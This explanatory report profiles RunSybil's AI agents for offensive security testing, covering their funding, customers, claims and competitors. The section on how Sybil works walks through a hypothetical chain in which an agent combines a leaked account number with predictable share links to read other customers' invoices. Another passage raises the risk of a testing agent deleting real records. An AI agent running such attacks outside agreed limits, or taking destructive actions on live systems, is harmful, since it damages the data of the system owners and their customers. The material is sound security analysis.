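RunSybil also reverses Red Team X's rule that engineers had to ask specific questions about a product. Herbert-Voss now criticises conventional testing for this limit, saying in a statement that it "only looks at what you tell them to test" (quoted in Bowden, 2026, *Enterprise Security Platform RunSybil Raises $40M in Funding*). The two positions are compatible because a salaried researcher's time is expensive, so somebody has to decide in advance how to use it. If software can explore a product for a few dollars an hour, the owner has much less reason to guess where the risks are.

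Ionescu set out their view of the technology in a 2025 talk, "AI Hackers: Past Present and Future of Autonomously Finding (and Exploiting) Vulnerabilities". According to the abstract in the programme of Summercon (2025), the talk would explain why older machine learning had struggled to find bugs that mattered, and how language models could already automate "major parts of vulnerability research". A year earlier, Ionescu had co-written a paper that found models had only limited ability to attack a server on their own.

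Ionescu had not necessarily changed their mind. Meta had given its models few tools, and building better ones is much of what a company like RunSybil does. The models had also improved, and "major parts" still leaves some of the work to people. By March 2026 RunSybil was making the bolder claim that Sybil found, exploited and documented vulnerabilities with no human involved.

### How Sybil tests a running application

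Sybil does black-box testing, which means testing a running system from outside without seeing its source code. According to SiliconANGLE's *RunSybil raises $40M to automate offensive security with AI agents* (2026), Sybil's agents use an application through its ordinary interfaces. They look for forgotten endpoints, which are addresses where a server still accepts requests, and for places where one user can get past the checks protecting another's data. They then try to combine minor flaws to reach something sensitive.

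The hypothetical invoicing company can illustrate how small flaws combine. Suppose it has added the missing ownership check, so customers can no longer read each other's invoices by changing a number in the web address. An agent starts with two test accounts, A and B. It reads the code that the website sends to every visitor's browser and finds the address of a server that the company left running after dropping an old phone app. The server lets any logged-in customer look up another customer's internal account number. A developer who noticed this would probably call it a minor leak, since the number alone doesn't give access to anything.

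The website also lets customers share an invoice through a private link. The agent creates a few of these links and finds that each is just the account number followed by the invoice number. This too would be minor if outsiders couldn't learn the account numbers, but the old server reveals them. The agent can log in as A, look up B's account number there, build a link to one of B's invoices and open it. If the invoice appears, the agent has shown, without touching a real customer's data, that any customer can read any other customer's invoices.

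A conventional scanner checks an application against a list of known patterns, and would probably miss this route because neither half matches one. A tool that reads source code could spot the predictable links, but would miss the route if the old phone server's code were in an archive that nobody had thought to scan. Goldman contrasts Sybil with one such tool, Anthropic's Claude Code Security, which examines code before a company releases it. Herbert-Voss compares reading code to studying dinosaur bones, which reveal an animal's structure but not how it behaved.

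Herbert-Voss's complaint that code analysis alone misses things applies equally to black-box testing alone. An agent outside the system can only attack what it can reach, while a tool with the source code can examine a feature that runs once a year or that only administrators see. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was reading source code when it found the old OpenBSD flaw, and an agent without it might well have missed the flaw. A company with the money would sensibly use both methods.

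Attacking a live system is also riskier than reading its code. An agent that presses a delete button to test whether the server checks permissions may delete somebody's records. Human testers pose the same risk and usually agree on limits with the customer first. Software that runs day and night needs limits at least as strict, but neither Goldman nor SiliconANGLE explains how RunSybil sets them.

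The main advantage over an annual test is timing. Menlo Ventures says RunSybil's product tests a customer's applications and infrastructure "on every deployment", that is, each time the customer releases new code. In the invoicing example, an agent could try the sharing links on the day they went live, whereas a penetration tester might not return for a year. SiliconANGLE reports that the agents learn from each interaction with a system and become more capable over time. This may only mean that they keep a map of what they have explored, which would save a lot of repeated work on a large application.

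### The 2026 funding round and the customers

On 18 March 2026 RunSybil announced that it had raised $40 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures. S32, Conviction and the Anthology Fund, a joint fund of Anthropic and Menlo Ventures, also invested. The individual investors included Elad Gil, Palo Alto Networks' chief executive Nikesh Arora, Datadog's president Amit Agarwal and Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean. RunSybil did not disclose its valuation. Menlo Ventures lists its 2026 investment as Series A, usually a startup's first large round after seed funding.

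Several of these investors know AI or security very well, so their money is a somewhat better sign than money from generalists. But they were betting on the company's future, so their investment is little evidence of how well Sybil worked in March 2026.

RunSybil named five customers: Cursor, which makes a coding tool; Notion, which makes software for notes and documents; Turbopuffer, a search database; Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies; and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer. It said its customers also included several major financial institutions and Fortune 500 companies, but declined to name them.

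All five named customers are fairly young technology companies, but TBPN Digest reports that RunSybil now targets large enterprises with decades-old code. Some of these enterprises have asked it to replace their bug bounty programmes entirely. The public customer list therefore offers little evidence about that market. A bank's old systems differ a lot from a startup's web application, and a failed test on the bank's systems could do more damage.

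Large customers such as banks, insurers and health companies also face legal and audit requirements, and Herbert-Voss told Goldman that RunSybil can satisfy auditors, regulators and compliance teams. He also wants to place RunSybil engineers with customers, because a chief technology officer may want the product while the security team fears it will replace them. RunSybil planned to spend the new money on engineering, security research and sales. Built In's undated count of 13 employees suggests the company was small before it could hire widely.

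### How well Sybil works

Ionescu told Goldman that customers had already reported finding critical vulnerabilities that traditional methods had missed. They said Sybil provides a "skill set that is notoriously difficult to find", and that the company had built it with "the experience of the best red teamers in the industry". On its Built In profile, RunSybil jokingly promises to put Dixie Flatline on every security team. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, Flatline is a dead hacker whose recorded mind helps the hero break into computers.

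Sybil quite plausibly finds flaws that earlier tests missed. Every test has limited time, so any new tester who looks hard at a complicated application will probably find something the last one overlooked. The customers' reports therefore don't show that Sybil is better than a good human tester. A fair comparison would give Sybil and several experienced testers the same applications, then compare how many real flaws each found and what each cost.

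The only performance figure in the coverage of the funding round is RunSybil's claim of 90% fewer false positives, or warnings about flaws that do not exist, than standard security scanners. Cutting 200 such warnings to 20, for example, could save an engineer days of work. A large reduction is believable for a system that exploits each flaw before reporting it, because a successful attack is strong evidence that the flaw is real.

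But SiliconANGLE's report of the figure does not name the scanners or the applications. The figure also does not account for flaws that Sybil misses, so a tool that reported nothing would cut false positives by 100%. The share of real vulnerabilities that Sybil finds would be more useful, and RunSybil would need a set of applications with known flaws to measure it.

Bug bounties could provide some outside evidence. TBPN Digest reports that RunSybil has repeatedly found authentication flaws about ten years old that earned good bounties. A company that pays a bounty has normally checked the report and has no reason to flatter the finder, so a payment would be better evidence than a customer's praise. The summary omits the products and the amounts, so the claim is hard to check.

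The British AI Security Institute's tests don't settle the question either, since the institute tested language models and not commercial products built around them. The tests do make Sybil's claims more believable than they would have been in 2024. But if a model that anyone can rent can take over a simulated network for about $50, customers may wonder what they are paying RunSybil for. They are probably paying for the work around the model, such as keeping the agents within agreed limits, checking their findings and producing reports that an auditor will accept, though rivals can do all of that too.

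### Competitors

Khosla told Goldman in March 2026 that RunSybil had little competition in its part of the offensive security market, though established companies such as Palo Alto Networks might eventually enter it. The claim of little competition was doubtful, because Wan and colleagues had already named the startup XBOW alongside RunSybil in 2024. XBOW raised $120 million at a valuation above $1 billion in the same month that RunSybil raised $40 million, according to Lazarus (2026), in *Why Lightspeed and Wiz’s Assaf Rappaport bet $37 million*. Khosla may have had a narrower market in mind, but he had also just led an investment in RunSybil.

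XBOW also makes it harder to accept Herbert-Voss's claim that RunSybil was the first to provide "comprehensive black-box testing using AI". The claim could still be defended, because there is no agreed standard for how much of an application a test must cover to be "comprehensive".

The field became more crowded over the rest of 2026. In June a New York startup called A announced $37 million in funding for AI that continuously attacks its customers' systems and helps fix what it finds. Lazarus reports that in one early trial A found 1.2 million sensitive customer records that had been exposed for seven years. A did not name the customer, so this story is as hard for outsiders to check as RunSybil's.

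SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026) reports that Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, introduced its own continuous testing by AI agents in July. This complicates RunSybil's hope of replacing bounties, because a company that already pays Bugcrowd can now buy AI testing from the same supplier and keep its human bug hunters.

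Horizon3, whose AI attacks a customer's own network, raised $250 million in August at a $2 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Horizon3 hits $2bn for AI that hacks your own network*). The raise was more than six times the size of RunSybil's round. In October the Amsterdam company Hadrian raised $40 million, the same amount as RunSybil, bringing its total to $65 million (Townsend, 2026, *Hadrian Raises $40 Million to Expand Autonomous Offensive Security Platform*).

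Judged by funding, RunSybil is one of the smaller competitors in a market where several others make nearly the same promise, though the best-funded company may not have the best product. Lazarus cites an estimate that the wider market for continuously checking a company's exposure to attack was worth $2.7 billion in 2025 and will reach $7 billion by 2033. That is growth of about 13% a year, which seems modest for the number of companies now raising money to serve it. The estimate could easily be too low if AI makes attacks much more common, as most of these companies expect.

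Arora, one of RunSybil's investors, is chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, the established company Khosla mentioned as a possible future rival. His personal stake doesn't commit Palo Alto Networks to anything. The company could still compete with RunSybil, partner with it or try to buy it.

### Ionescu's role in 2026

Menlo Ventures' page lists Ionescu as co-founder and chief technology officer, and Herbert-Voss, under the fuller first name Ariel, as co-founder and chief executive. The page includes the 2026 investment, so it is more recent than the Summercon biography from the 2025 conference. It has no exact date and doesn't show who held the job in December 2026, but there is no sign that Ionescu has left or changed jobs.

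The founders' titles are clearer than how they divide the work. Herbert-Voss made the company's main statements about the funding round, and Ionescu spoke to Goldman about what Sybil could do and the expertise behind it. According to his Summercon biography, Ionescu works with the team that builds RunSybil's "AI hackbots and hackbot accessories", which suggests a hands-on job, at least in 2025. The company had so few employees that he probably had to write code or test the agents as well as manage the people who did.
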